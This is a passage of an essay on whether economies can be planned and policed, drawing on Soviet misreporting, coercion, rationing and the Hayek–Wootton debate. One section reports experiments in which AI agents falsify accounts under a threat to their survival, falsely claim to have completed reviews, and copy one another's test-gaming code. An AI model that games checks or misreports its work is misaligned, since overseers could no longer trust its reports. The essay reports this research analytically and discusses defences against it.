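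Firms in market economies falsify accounts too, particularly when managers' pay depends on results. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6 per cent of firms with no performance-related pay for senior executives had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of firms where it made up more than half of their pay. This suggests that a planner could reduce false reporting by making less depend on a single target, although the correlation doesn't prove that bonuses caused the fraud.

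### Grain quotas and the Chinese famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961. The central government blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests, which led it to take too much grain. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) accepts that officials inflated the figures, but argues that another fault in the system killed many people.

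Meng and colleagues report that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,329 calories of food per person per day. They estimate that about 804 were enough to prevent mass death, given the number of children and old people. Even if the official figures were somewhat too high, the average was well above this minimum, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed.

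They also found that famine death rates were higher in places that normally produced more grain per person. To see how this could happen, suppose the state wants to leave every district with 200 kilograms per person and sets its quotas in advance using past harvests. The harvest then falls by a quarter everywhere, but the quotas stay the same.

| Kilograms per person | Fertile district | Poor district |
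|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Quota set in advance | 200 | 40 |
| Actual harvest | 300 | 180 |
| Grain left after the quota | 100 | 140 |

The fertile district still grows more grain but has less to eat, because its quota rises with expected output and doesn't adjust to the actual harvest. This happens even though nobody in the example has lied. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths. The remaining deaths could have had other causes, including false reports and political zeal.

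The pattern could have been an artefact of exaggerated harvest figures if the exaggeration was greatest in the worst-hit provinces. Meng and colleagues therefore reconstructed harvests from weather, growing conditions, land area and rural population, and found the same pattern. They also used the 1990 census to count the survivors born in each county around the time of the famine. Places with better conditions for growing grain had unusually few of these survivors, and this held within provinces too. The estimate of 32 to 43 per cent is rough, but the link between fertile land and deaths doesn't depend on the reported harvests.

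The researchers attribute the inflexible quotas to weak administration and political tension, which made it hard for the government to learn about a bad harvest and respond. Satellite crop estimates could now supply that information within weeks, but they would help only if the government was willing to lower the quotas. China did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after many people had died.

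### Why ministries resisted a computer network

Victor Glushkov hoped that OGAS, his proposed Soviet computer network, would get factory data to planners quickly and through fewer offices. The design connected a computing centre in Moscow with about 200 regional centres and thousands of local ones. Benjamin Peters tells its history in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

Each ministry controlled what Gosplan knew about its factories, and used that control when bargaining over targets and supplies. OGAS threatened that control. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration also competed to run the network and receive its funding. In 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full scheme. Ministries then built separate systems for their own enterprises, and many of these systems could not exchange data.

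Peters considers this rivalry more important than any technical weakness. However, the system would have been extremely expensive, so nobody can be sure it would have worked even with united support. Officials who benefited from poor information had enough power to preserve it. An AI planner could meet the same resistance, because people would have to install its sensors and give it access to the accounts.

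### What sensors and AI auditors would detect

Modern equipment would expose many of the frauds in Harrison's files. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan overstated its yields in 1958 by growing part of the crop on undeclared land, which a satellite could now detect. Numbered tags would make it harder to count the same cow in several provinces. Photographs would show an apartment block without a roof. Software that compared accounts could flag the farms that bought back their own potatoes, or the Cheliabinsk builders who completed more than half of the 1960 housing plan in December.

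Satellites have already helped to measure how much governments exaggerate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official economic growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with growth in the light they gave off at night, which is much harder to fake. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

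*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier night-lights study by Magee and Doces, put the exaggeration at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year, which is broadly consistent with Martinez's estimate. But the older satellite images that Martinez used are blurred and don't show differences between very bright places, according to Gibson's *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*. Democracies are also an imperfect baseline, because they over-report growth too, according to a working paper by Chan and co-authors. The paper found that an overstatement of about 1 per cent preceded a rise of 0.5 per cent in support for the government.

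Most autocracies in this period did not have centrally planned economies, so the finding is about governments that face few checks on what they publish. It is relevant to planning mainly because of which figures those governments falsified. In the interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022), Martinez explains that autocracies tend not to inflate trade figures, which other countries can check. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption. Governments seem to have responded to outside evidence by falsifying the figures that nobody else could verify.

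Factory managers could adapt in the same way. A sensor can show that a furnace made 80 tonnes last week, but not that it could have made 100. A planner can estimate its capacity by comparing it with similar furnaces, unless their managers are all holding back output. A log of steel delivered to a mine does not show how much the mine needed. A manager who wants to keep a generous steel allowance can waste some of it, even with a sensor recording its use.

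Managers can also make sensors record what the planner wants without actually doing it. Gmeiner and Harper give the example of drivers who put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes, and they expect similar tricks at every level of an AI-planned economy, because each local plan gives somebody a reason to influence its data. They go too far in suggesting that manipulating information would become the only way to get ahead, since a planner could still reward real output. They argue more persuasively that the people who run the data system would have a new source of power, because they could falsify figures without touching a machine.

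More monitoring may also make people less honest when they think nobody is watching. Harrison cites experiments in which monitoring deterred dishonesty but weakened people's own inclination to tell the truth. This is a reason to monitor only a few physical quantities and to have them checked well by someone who doesn't answer to the managers or their ministry. The local party knew about the tank factory's false report and helped to hide it, so a better sensor that reported only to the local party would not have helped.

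### Whether AI managers tell the truth

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can misreport even though they need no bonus and have no career to protect. A planner who put them in charge of factories might therefore still face these problems.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests an AI agent that does have something to lose. The agent prepares a company's annual financial reports for 2020 to 2024 under a threat to its own survival, and believes that hardly anyone will check what it does to the raw data. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not adjust a healthy profit for 2020 but falsified the accounts in a later year. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and the researchers designed the situation to tempt it. Still, a planner that threatened to replace any AI manager that missed a target would create a similar temptation.

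AI auditors can be unreliable without any such threat. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of test runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Runs with exaggerated claims were also more likely to miss planted defects. A planner should therefore check which ledgers an AI auditor opened rather than rely on its claim to have read them all.

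The closest parallel with Soviet managers is an experiment on cheating among AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The faulty test is much like a production target that a factory manager cannot meet honestly. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could obey and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

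In most of the experiments, the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record showing one another's work and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated.

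Detecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer running on the same model approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves, although it was nearly always marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 per cent cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted.

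Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This resembles Harrison's picture of managers copying one another, except that the agents had no salaries or promotions to gain. In a separate test, agents cheated in 14 per cent of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail, but never when the record was empty. A planner who visibly penalises honest reports of failure may therefore encourage false ones from AI agents as well as from human managers.

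These results come from programming tasks, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The results also vary greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another group's study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheating far more often than an OpenAI model did, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Cheating also did not always persist. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

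Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models exploit their scoring systems in more sophisticated ways, so a planner cannot count on the problem disappearing as AI improves. Vaid proposes withholding acceptance until work passes hidden tests and ensuring that honest warnings reach the team first. The equivalent in a factory would be to confirm that the steel exists before recording the target as met, and to let a manager, human or AI, report that the target is impossible.

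## How planned economies enforced the plan

The third premise also holds that the authority must police the plan because people misreport and evade. Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, distinguishes economic coercion, which directs people's work and purchases and punishes those who damage the ruler's economic interests, from repression, which punishes political disloyalty. An auditor who weighs the steel in a mill's yard is enforcing the plan, while an officer who opens a file on the foreman for mocking the party leader is engaged in repression, even if the same government pays them both. Critics of planning often overlook this distinction when they infer a police state from the need to police the plan. The Soviet Union appears to prove them right only because it had both a compulsory plan and a powerful secret police.

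The Soviet state enforced the plan against managers, workers and illegal traders. Managers were a target because they received both orders and the resources to carry them out, and *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison 2003) argues that anyone in that position is tempted to shirk or steal. The state watched managers through accountants, finance ministry auditors, the state bank's payment records and transport police. It could measure output imperfectly this way, but nobody could observe effort at a reasonable cost, so it relied on bonuses and the threat of dismissal. Managers feared dismissal because they stood to lose high pay and privileges, but ordinary workers hardly feared it, because labour was scarce and another factory would usually take them. This helps to explain why the government turned to the criminal law to control workers.

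### The law on lateness and quitting

From 27 June 1940, Soviet workers could not leave a job without the director's permission. The decree, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost* (1940), set a penalty of two to four months in prison for quitting. For absence without good reason, a court could sentence a worker to up to six months of "correctional labor" at the same workplace, with up to a quarter of wages withheld. An earlier order counted lateness of 20 minutes or more as absence. Directors could be prosecuted for failing to prosecute offenders, so the government evidently expected them to ignore violations.

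Sokolov, in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, gives the number of convictions for each year.

| | Lateness or absence | Quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from late June) | 1,770,000 | 312,000 |
| 1942 | 1,275,000 | 297,000 |
| 1945 | 942,000 | 117,000 |
| 1949 | 517,000 | 268,000 |
| 1952 | 148,000 | 180,000 |
| All years, 1940–52 | 10.9 million | 2.8 million |

These figures count convictions, so a worker sentenced twice appears twice. They exclude roughly a million more convictions under a December 1941 law that treated leaving a military plant as desertion, punishable by five to eight years in a labour camp.

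The decree seems to have reduced turnover at first. In iron and steel, the share of workers leaving each month fell from 6.6 per cent just before the decree to 1.9 per cent by the end of 1940. But dismissals for absence, which the decree abolished, had made up 4.2 percentage points of the earlier figure. If Sokolov's figures are comparable, other departures fell only from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent a month. The effect also faded. In 1947, with the law still in force, annual turnover was 36 per cent in metallurgy, 54 per cent in coal mining and 64 per cent in construction.

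Local officials had good reasons to shield people. A director short of workers gained little by taking one to court, and Sokolov reports that managers concealed absences when it suited them. Much lateness wasn't the workers' fault. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Labor Discipline* says people found ways around even this decree because transport was overcrowded, machinery was broken and labour was short.

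Kragh's *Stalinist Labour Coercion during World War II* (2011) lists four limits on enforcement: collusion, the resources needed to find offenders, an overloaded administration, and convictions of absent defendants. Such convictions were common, and towards the end of the war about 200,000 "labour deserters" sentenced in this way were still at large. Many had jobs other than the ones the state had assigned to them, and some produced letters from neighbours or hospital staff to justify leaving. Kragh's *Soviet Labour Law during the Second World War* (2011) concludes that enforcement was weak in practice, even though the system convicted more than a million people a year.

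According to Harrison, even loyal officials were refusing to apply the rules by the late 1940s. In 1951 the government replaced most court penalties for absence with workplace discipline. Von Geldern, in *Labor Reforms*, dates the final repeal to 25 April 1956.

Soviet planning continued for 35 years after criminal penalties for lateness ended, so it cannot have depended on them. Gregory and Harrison (2004) argue in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* that economic results improved after Stalin's successors reduced the coercion of labour. The state did still monitor individual workers. From 1938 every worker had a labour book that recorded their jobs, rewards and punishments, but not their opinions.

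### The second economy

In 1977 the economist Gregory Grossman described the Soviet Union's "second economy", by which he meant all production and trade that people carried on for private gain or in knowing breach of the law. So it included legally selling vegetables from a family plot, as well as siphoning petrol from a state lorry, doing private building work on weekends with stolen cement, and keeping good shoes under a shop counter for customers who paid extra.

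Its size is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from emigrants. Gur Ofer and Aaron Vinokur surveyed emigrants to Israel and put private earnings at around a tenth of urban household income in the 1970s. Grossman's survey of emigrants to the United States suggested a share closer to 30 per cent. The surveys used different definitions of private income, and emigrants came disproportionately from particular cities and ethnic groups. Even at the lower figure, evasion was an ordinary part of life despite the state's enormous police apparatus.

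The laws were severe. Under a decree of June 1947, stealing state property carried a sentence of seven to ten years, and Sokolov writes that the campaign that followed sent hundreds of thousands of people to prison and the camps. In 1961 the government made large-scale currency dealing punishable by death. Yet officials tolerated much petty trading, partly because they took bribes and bought goods from the traders. The trading also relieved shortages that the plan had caused. Factories employed fixers who bartered for missing parts, and many enterprises would have missed their targets without them.

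Heinzen's *Conspiracies Large and Small* (2025) reviews a book by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk about Nikolai Pavlenko, who ran a private construction business disguised as a military unit. Pavlenko won contracts from state organisations and built roads for them until the authorities arrested him in 1952. If an inspector had shut him down earlier, the state would have enforced the law but gone without the roads he built afterwards.

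The economist James Millar called the later tolerance Leonid Brezhnev's "Little Deal" with the urban population. Harrison thinks it sometimes improved the allocation of resources but weakened the state's control over its own property. Illegal trade also made political punishment easier, because when nearly everyone has bought something illegally, an official who wants to punish a critic can usually find an economic offence. Any plan that bans private trade gives officials this means of political control, and the more it forbids, the more people they can punish. A planner who let people resell goods would create far fewer offenders.

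### When coercion holds together

Harrison (2002) models how a command economy can be stable for decades and then collapse. The ruler first decides whether to pay for monitoring, which prevents theft and lets the ruler tie rewards and penalties to output. Producers then decide whether to work hard. Finally, the ruler decides whether to carry out the promised rewards and penalties.

Suppose a worker's extra effort adds 50 rubles a month to output, and the worker would need 30 rubles to make the effort worthwhile. Monitoring costs the ruler 30 rubles and prevents 10 rubles of theft. The penalty for slacking is as unpleasant to the worker as losing 20 rubles. A bonus of just over 10 rubles is then enough, because hard work also avoids the penalty. The ruler gains 60 rubles in extra output and prevented theft, spends about 40 on monitoring and the bonus, and keeps about 20.

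If workers stop believing in the penalty, the bonus has to exceed 30 rubles. The ruler's gain disappears and there is no longer any point in monitoring. In general, the arrangement can work only if there is a reward r that satisfies

e − p < r < f + s − m

where e is the cost of effort to the worker, p the expected penalty, f the extra output, s the theft prevented and m the cost of monitoring. (When the game is repeated, the upper limit is a little lower, because a ruler can always save money today by breaking a promise.) A ruler could punish a strike to make the penalty believable again, but taking trained people out of their jobs wastes their skills, and this becomes more expensive as the workforce becomes better educated.

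Harrison argues that monitoring also became more expensive as products grew more varied and services, whose output nobody measured well, expanded to a third of employment. Official spending on administration does not show this. Harrison instead points to the growth in Communist Party membership, from under 1 per cent of adults in the early 1920s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s, because party branches checked on managers in every workplace. This is weak evidence, since many people joined to advance their careers and members may have spent little time checking.

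The discipline campaign of 1982–83 was meant to make penalties believable again without bringing back Stalin's laws. Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for 15 years, became Soviet leader in November 1982. Police began stopping people in shops, cinemas and bathhouses during working hours to ask why they weren't at work. Managers punished more breaches of discipline, and according to Harrison, effort improved for a few years. Official industrial growth rose from about 3 per cent in 1982 to about 4 per cent in 1983.

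It's hard to say how much of this the campaign caused, because pressure on prices eased briefly at the same time. Nobody knows what the extra monitoring cost. The raids were closer to population surveillance than a factory audit is, since the police identified individuals in public places, although they were looking for truants rather than dissidents.

Under Mikhail Gorbachev the threat of punishment lost its force. When workers struck in the summer of 1989, the government made concessions and did not punish them. Output per head still grew slightly that year but began to collapse in 1990. Harrison interprets this as the moment when workers discovered that the state would not carry out its threats. The timing fits, but the state's finances were also deteriorating. The budget deficit rose from 4.6 per cent of revenue plus deficit in 1985 to 18.6 per cent in 1989. One collapse is not enough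 evidence to tell which mattered more. If Harrison is right, the Soviet plan depended on fear by then because it no longer produced enough to pay people properly.

### What the secret police did in factories

Alec Nove, who proposed the "law of equal cheating", thought the secret police hardly mattered to planning. He wrote that factory informers were more likely to be "roused by a disrespectful remark about Stalin" than by an overspent wage fund. *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2013) tested this view against KGB records from Soviet Lithuania and found it partly right.

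Under Stalin, the secret police investigated failures to meet the plan in order to find disloyal people. When they thought they had found some, they removed them and left other agencies to repair the plan. The waves of terror did not coincide with bad economic news. Most of the economic reports that reached the leadership while Stalin was preparing the Great Terror of 1937–38 were favourable.

After Stalin, the KGB's routine work was to vet people for responsible jobs and investigate anything unusual, from a burnt hayrick to a derailed train. In February 1969 the managers of a parts factory in the Lithuanian town of Ukmergė cut piece rates because they had overspent their wage fund. The workers went on strike for one shift. A KGB captain arrived, listened to everyone and decided that the cut was correct but too sudden. He told the managers to communicate better and the workers to go back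 to work, and recommended punishment for the strike's leaders. A labour mediator could have done all of this except the punishment, which required a police force.

Harrison and Zaksauskienė conclude that without the KGB, unauthorised initiatives would have disrupted Soviet plans. This is the best historical evidence that planning needs political policing, but they define disruption broadly enough to include citizens finding out about government business, demanding explanations and asking for a say. Some plans might survive that, as the budgets of elected governments do, but the party's monopoly on decisions could not have.

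Comparing countries also weakens the link. Harrison and Zaksauskienė count security staff and informers together, per thousand residents:

| | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1935 | 3.1 |
| Soviet Lithuania, 1970 | 3.8 |
| Poland, 1970 | 1.0 |
| Poland, 1985 | 2.8 |
| East Germany, final years | 17.0 |

Agencies defined informers differently, so small gaps between countries mean little. But East Germany's density of informers was 17 times Poland's 1970 density, a gap far larger than any difference in how much the two countries planned their economies. Poland's figure nearly tripled by 1985, after the rise and suppression of the Solidarity trade union, as one would expect if the number of informers followed the threat to the party. Poland's economy was in serious trouble by the 1980s, so its example does not show that a lightly policed plan works well.

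Gregory and Harrison describe how coercion made mistakes in allocating labour and capital more likely, and how subordinates protected themselves through personal connections. Stalin's leadership often mistook this self-protection for treason and responded with new repression. Economic policing thus contributed to political policing, because the rulers could not tell frightened managers from enemies. A government could avoid this by not treating missed targets as evidence of disloyalty, but nothing in central planning forces it to do so.

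### The cost of secrecy and informers

Political policing also made planning harder. *Secrecy and the Soviet State* (Harrison, 2023) summarises the argument of Harrison's book *Secret Leviathan* that secrecy acted like a tax on every piece of government business. Officials had to register, store and account for secret papers, and then account for the registers. Harrison and Zaksauskienė cite an estimate that this paperwork took a third of staff time at the KGB in Lithuania. The share may have been lower at a ministry that handled fewer secrets.

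The location of a labour camp was a state secret, which the authorities guarded more closely from 1949. *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2010) shows that camps then struggled to do business because their trading partners were not allowed to know where the camps were. Officials spent years working around the problem but never solved it.

Secrecy also kept Soviet leaders themselves from knowing, by the 1980s, what the country was spending on defence. This was a serious problem for planners, because every material balance, such as the one for steel, had to include the amount the military would take. The KGB also screened appointments, even those of workshop heads and teachers, which gave managers who wanted to avoid delay a reason to prefer candidates with clean files to more capable ones.

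Harrison believes that Soviet leaders accepted this loss of capacity in return for security in power. He also thinks that a little secrecy makes a state more capable. Åslund disagrees in a review of *Secret Leviathan* (2023), pointing out that the Nordic countries have practised extreme openness since the eighteenth century and have very capable governments. Either way, Soviet secrecy went well beyond any level that could have helped the planners.

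The clearest evidence on informers comes from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared places with different densities of informers for the Stasi, the East German secret police. Because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or poor, they compared neighbouring areas on either side of administrative borders, which should otherwise be similar. They combined this with an instrumental variable, a method that uses only the variation in informer density that came from how the Stasi was organised and excludes variation that may reflect local conditions.

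After German reunification, people in areas that once had more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. Lichter and colleagues also found that these areas had lower incomes, less self-employment and more exposure to unemployment, and that the differences lasted.

The design deals well with the obvious objection, but it assumes that districts did not also differ in other policies that stopped at the same borders. All of East Germany was under heavy surveillance, so the study compares districts with more informers to districts with fewer, not to districts with none. It also measures life under capitalism after 1990, when trust and self-employment may have mattered more than they did under the plan. It therefore provides little evidence about whether informers helped East German factories meet their targets. It does suggest that informers continue to harm a society long after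 the planned economy has ended.

### Rationing in Britain and the United States

Britain and America controlled their economies during the Second World War without a political police, which suggests that planning does not require one. Both governments fixed prices, allocated scarce materials and rationed consumer goods. American car factories stopped making cars for civilians in 1942 because the government ordered them to. Firms stayed in private hands, so these economies were only partly planned, but people had the same temptations to cheat as in a fully planned economy.

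Much of the monitoring relied on coupons. A customer needed both money and coupons to buy sugar, and the grocer had to pass the coupons up the supply chain to get more stock. If a grocer received 500 kilos of sugar and sold 50 of them without coupons, he could hand over coupons for only 450, and his next delivery would be 50 kilos smaller. In the United States, banks kept coupon accounts for traders much as they kept money accounts. The authorities could check a shop's coupons against its deliveries without knowing what any particular family had bought. Traders could still evade the controls by using stolen or forged coupons, or by collecting the required coupons but charging more than the legal price.

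About 5,500 local boards, staffed mostly by volunteers, ran rationing in American towns. They issued ration books and decided, for example, whether a doctor or a travelling salesman should get extra petrol. The boards needed personal information to do this, but people gave it to their neighbours to get rations, and the boards had no reason to ask how they voted.

Compliance was incomplete. The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who had worked in the American price-control agency, later estimated that about one in fifteen of the country's three million businesses received a serious sanction. Officials thought around 5 per cent of petrol was sold on the black market. The share was probably higher for meat, since a farmer could slaughter a cow and sell it locally without any records.

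Harrison draws on a comparison of the two countries by the economists Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff. Britain spent more on enforcing its food rules, detected small offences more often and prosecuted them, and people there largely accepted the restrictions as fair. The United States gave its inspectors too few resources, so rule-breaking spread unpunished and the system decayed. The comparison can't exclude other causes, such as the greater danger Britain faced and its dependence on imports, which passed through a few ports and were easy to count. But it is evidence against the fourth premise, that policing erodes consent. People may be more willing to obey when they can see that their neighbours have to obey too.

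Britain also restricted workers. From 1941, people in essential industries needed official permission to leave their jobs, and courts could punish persistent absence. When miners at Betteshanger in Kent struck illegally in January 1942, the government prosecuted about a thousand of them and jailed three union officials. The strike continued, most of the men never paid their fines, and the government released the officials within weeks. Prosecuting workers kept them from working, a difficulty Soviet directors also faced, but British ministers gave way much sooner.

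Both countries also had political policing. Britain detained fascist sympathisers without trial, and the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. But these measures were unrelated to rationing, which would have worked the same way without them. Rationing in both countries is therefore a counterexample to the claim that enforcing a plan requires the surveillance of opinion.

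Wartime controls are a limited precedent for permanent planning because they operated under unusual conditions. Most people shared the aim of winning the war and expected the controls to end with it. Governments started from the prices and production patterns of a peacetime market, which remained a reasonable guide for a few years. Over time, firms cut quality to get around fixed prices, and the old prices matched new conditions less and less. American controls broke down in 1946, when farmers held back cattle to wait for higher prices. Britain kept some rationing until 1954, so controls could outlast the war, but rationing a short list of basic foods for nine years is a much smaller task than planning an economy permanently.

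### What AI does to the cost of watching

AI makes monitoring cheaper, though the best recent evidence concerns political surveillance more than stocktaking. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) argues that for years, governments could collect more data than they could analyse. A decade ago, the main success the US National Security Agency could show for its mass data collection was tracing a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. London is full of cameras whose footage nobody watches. Language models can now connect such records and analyse them as they arrive, and Ball concludes that pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets.

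Ball bases this on interviews with police, former intelligence officers and people in technology companies, and gives no figures for cost. The opening scenario, in which American agencies use AI to identify and arrest protesters, is hypothetical but relies on existing tools. It is set in a market economy, not a planned one.

Harrison's inequality also suggests a more hopeful possibility, that cheap monitoring of output could let planners rely on pay instead of fear. In the example with the worker, monitoring cost 30 rubles, and the arrangement failed once the worker stopped fearing the penalty. If AI cut the cost of monitoring to 5 rubles, the ruler could pay the full 30-ruble bonus, threaten nobody and still keep 25. Cheap monitoring would help most with goods that are easy to count, such as sugar, cement and petrol, and less where managers can fool the sensors or the planner has asked for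 the wrong thing, as with the tinned seaweed.

But political surveillance gets cheaper at the same time. East Germany needed about 270,000 staff and informers to watch 16 million people, and each of them had to be recruited, managed and to some extent trusted. Software that reads messages removes much of that expense. A system that tracks cement does not have to read messages, and the two functions are technically easy to keep separate. However, governments once had to decide whether watching a harmless critic was worth an officer's time, and that restraint is disappearing whether or not they plan the economy.

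AI could also change what happens when people refuse to cooperate. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which production and military power no longer depend on a country's population, so elites have less reason to maintain democratic institutions. The paper presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic risk, and is mainly about powerful AI companies rather than planners. In Harrison's terms, though, a ruler whose machines do the work would lose little output to a strike and few useful skills by punishing the strikers. The Soviet government, by contrast, made concessions to striking miners in 1989 partly because it still needed them to dig coal.

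## Consent to a plan and its legitimacy

The argument's fourth premise is that policing a plan erodes people's consent to it. A government can survive without consent as long as people obey for other reasons. A Soviet worker who arrived on time in 1941 may have believed in the plan, feared prison or needed the wage, and the attendance record would look the same in each case. An authority is legitimate when the people it rules accept its right to decide, even if they dislike the decision and could probably get away with ignoring it.

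### Fair procedures and good results

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, gives two reasons why people might have a moral duty to obey a decision that goes against their wishes. Input legitimacy comes from the procedure, and people should comply because the decision expresses what they collectively wanted. Output legitimacy comes from results, and people should comply because the government solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. For example, a ration of two eggs a week might be acceptable because an elected parliament voted for it, or because everyone actually receives two eggs.

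For Scharpf, output legitimacy requires both good results and protections, such as individual rights and independent courts, that stop a majority from abusing its power. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether officials are accountable, open about what they do and willing to consult in their work between the vote and the result.

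Winning a vote may not make a plan legitimate either. Scharpf argues that majority rule creates a duty to obey only if the minority can trust the majority to care about its welfare, which requires some sense of belonging to the same community. A comprehensive plan requires more of that trust, because the losing side could lose its industry and not just pay a little more tax. Requiring everyone's agreement would protect the minority but let any group block the plan.

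In later work, Scharpf treats legitimacy as a relationship rather than a fixed property of a policy. Whether people tolerate a food ration can depend on which government imposes it, as the broad acceptance of wartime rationing in Britain suggests.

### Hayek on planning and democracy

Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people in a democracy cannot reach the agreement that a full economic plan requires. A planner with limited steel may have to choose between hospital beds and tractors, and a goal like "the general welfare" does not settle the choice. Settling every such choice would require a complete ranking of everyone's needs, which Hayek called a complete ethical code, and no society has such a code. People in a market have not had to agree on whether beds or tractors matter more, so they either have no view or disagree.

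People can agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on what it is for. Hayek compared them to travellers who commit to a journey together before choosing a destination and may all end up somewhere most of them did not want to go.

Voting may not produce a plan even when everyone wants one. Suppose a parliament has three equal parties, which favour a hospital plan, a housing plan and a railway plan respectively. Each party would rather have no plan than a rival's, so each plan loses to "no plan" by two votes to one. Voting item by item does not help, because majorities might approve the hospitals, the houses and the railways separately when there is only enough steel for two of them.

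Hayek expected parliament to hand planning to experts. He did not object to delegating a task when parliament had agreed on the aim, as when a general receives orders to win a campaign. But an economic planner has to choose among aims, and only someone who knows all the facts can see which aims conflict. The experts would therefore impose their own ranking of aims. If separate agencies planned separate industries, their plans would not fit together, and people would start to demand a single leader with the power to get things done. Elections might continue, but voters would only confirm whoever already held power.

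He also rejected the idea that a dictatorship over the economy could leave the rest of life alone. A newspaper needs paper and a church needs a building, so an authority that controls all the means can decide which ends people are able to pursue.

The argument is strongest against a binding plan that covers everything. It is less convincing about compromise, which Hayek thought could not produce a coherent plan. In the example, the hospital and housing parties could agree to build half of each, and both might prefer that to no plan. Leontief's method can then turn their agreement on final goods into consistent orders for steel and coal. In 1944 only experts could have found out which demands conflicted. A computer could now show every member of parliament how many fewer houses could be built if they added a hospital. The members would still have to agree on the trade-off, but they would not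 need to leave the choice to experts.

Hayek also claimed that once a state directly controls more than half of national income, as he said the German state did in 1928, it indirectly controls almost the whole economy. Public spending in France has been at or above half of national income for decades, and France is still a democracy. But much of this money goes to pensions and benefits that people spend as they like, so France is stronger evidence against Hayek's threshold than against his view of planned production.

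### Wootton's reply

The British economist and social scientist Barbara Wootton answered Hayek in *Freedom under Planning* (1945). Hebenton and O'Neill (2024), in *Freedom, State, and Market*, quote her remark that "every economy in the world is a mixture of plan and no-plan". Wootton argued that a government could plan investment and employment while people still chose their own jobs and purchases, and that such a plan needs agreement on a few priorities, not a complete ethical code. She also thought Hayek's side drew careless conclusions about planning from the Soviet Union, which had never tried to protect political freedom.

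She argued that markets cannot provide some of the things people want. A person can buy a theatre ticket, but "no one can buy full employment, however much he wants it". People who want full employment or less inequality have to seek them through collective decisions. And a legal right to choose a job means little to somebody who must take the first one available.

Wootton and Hayek had already debated planning as members of Federal Union, a British organisation that campaigned for a federation of democracies. *Barbara Wootton, Friedrich Hayek and the debate on democratic federalism* (Rosenboim, 2014) reports that Wootton believed social research could discover people's basic needs, while Hayek denied that any scientific method could. Hayek blamed the fall of the Weimar Republic on the inability of German democrats to agree, while Wootton blamed it on poverty and strife. The republic's last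 government with a parliamentary majority broke up in March 1930 over contributions to unemployment insurance, which is consistent with both accounts.

British history after 1945 supports Wootton. The Labour government nationalised coal, the railways and steel, kept rationing, and for a time restored some power to direct workers to jobs. It then lost the 1951 election and left office. Partial planning did not lead to dictatorship there, though Britain never attempted the comprehensive plan that Hayek mainly had in mind.

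Wootton's position has two weak points. The Harvard Crimson's *The Bookshelf* noted that planned production means planned wages, which brings the planner into conflict with unions that bargain freely. Wootton also relied on alert, confident citizens to keep the planners in check, and admitted that this was circular, because wise planning both produces such citizens and depends on them.

### Planning by negotiation

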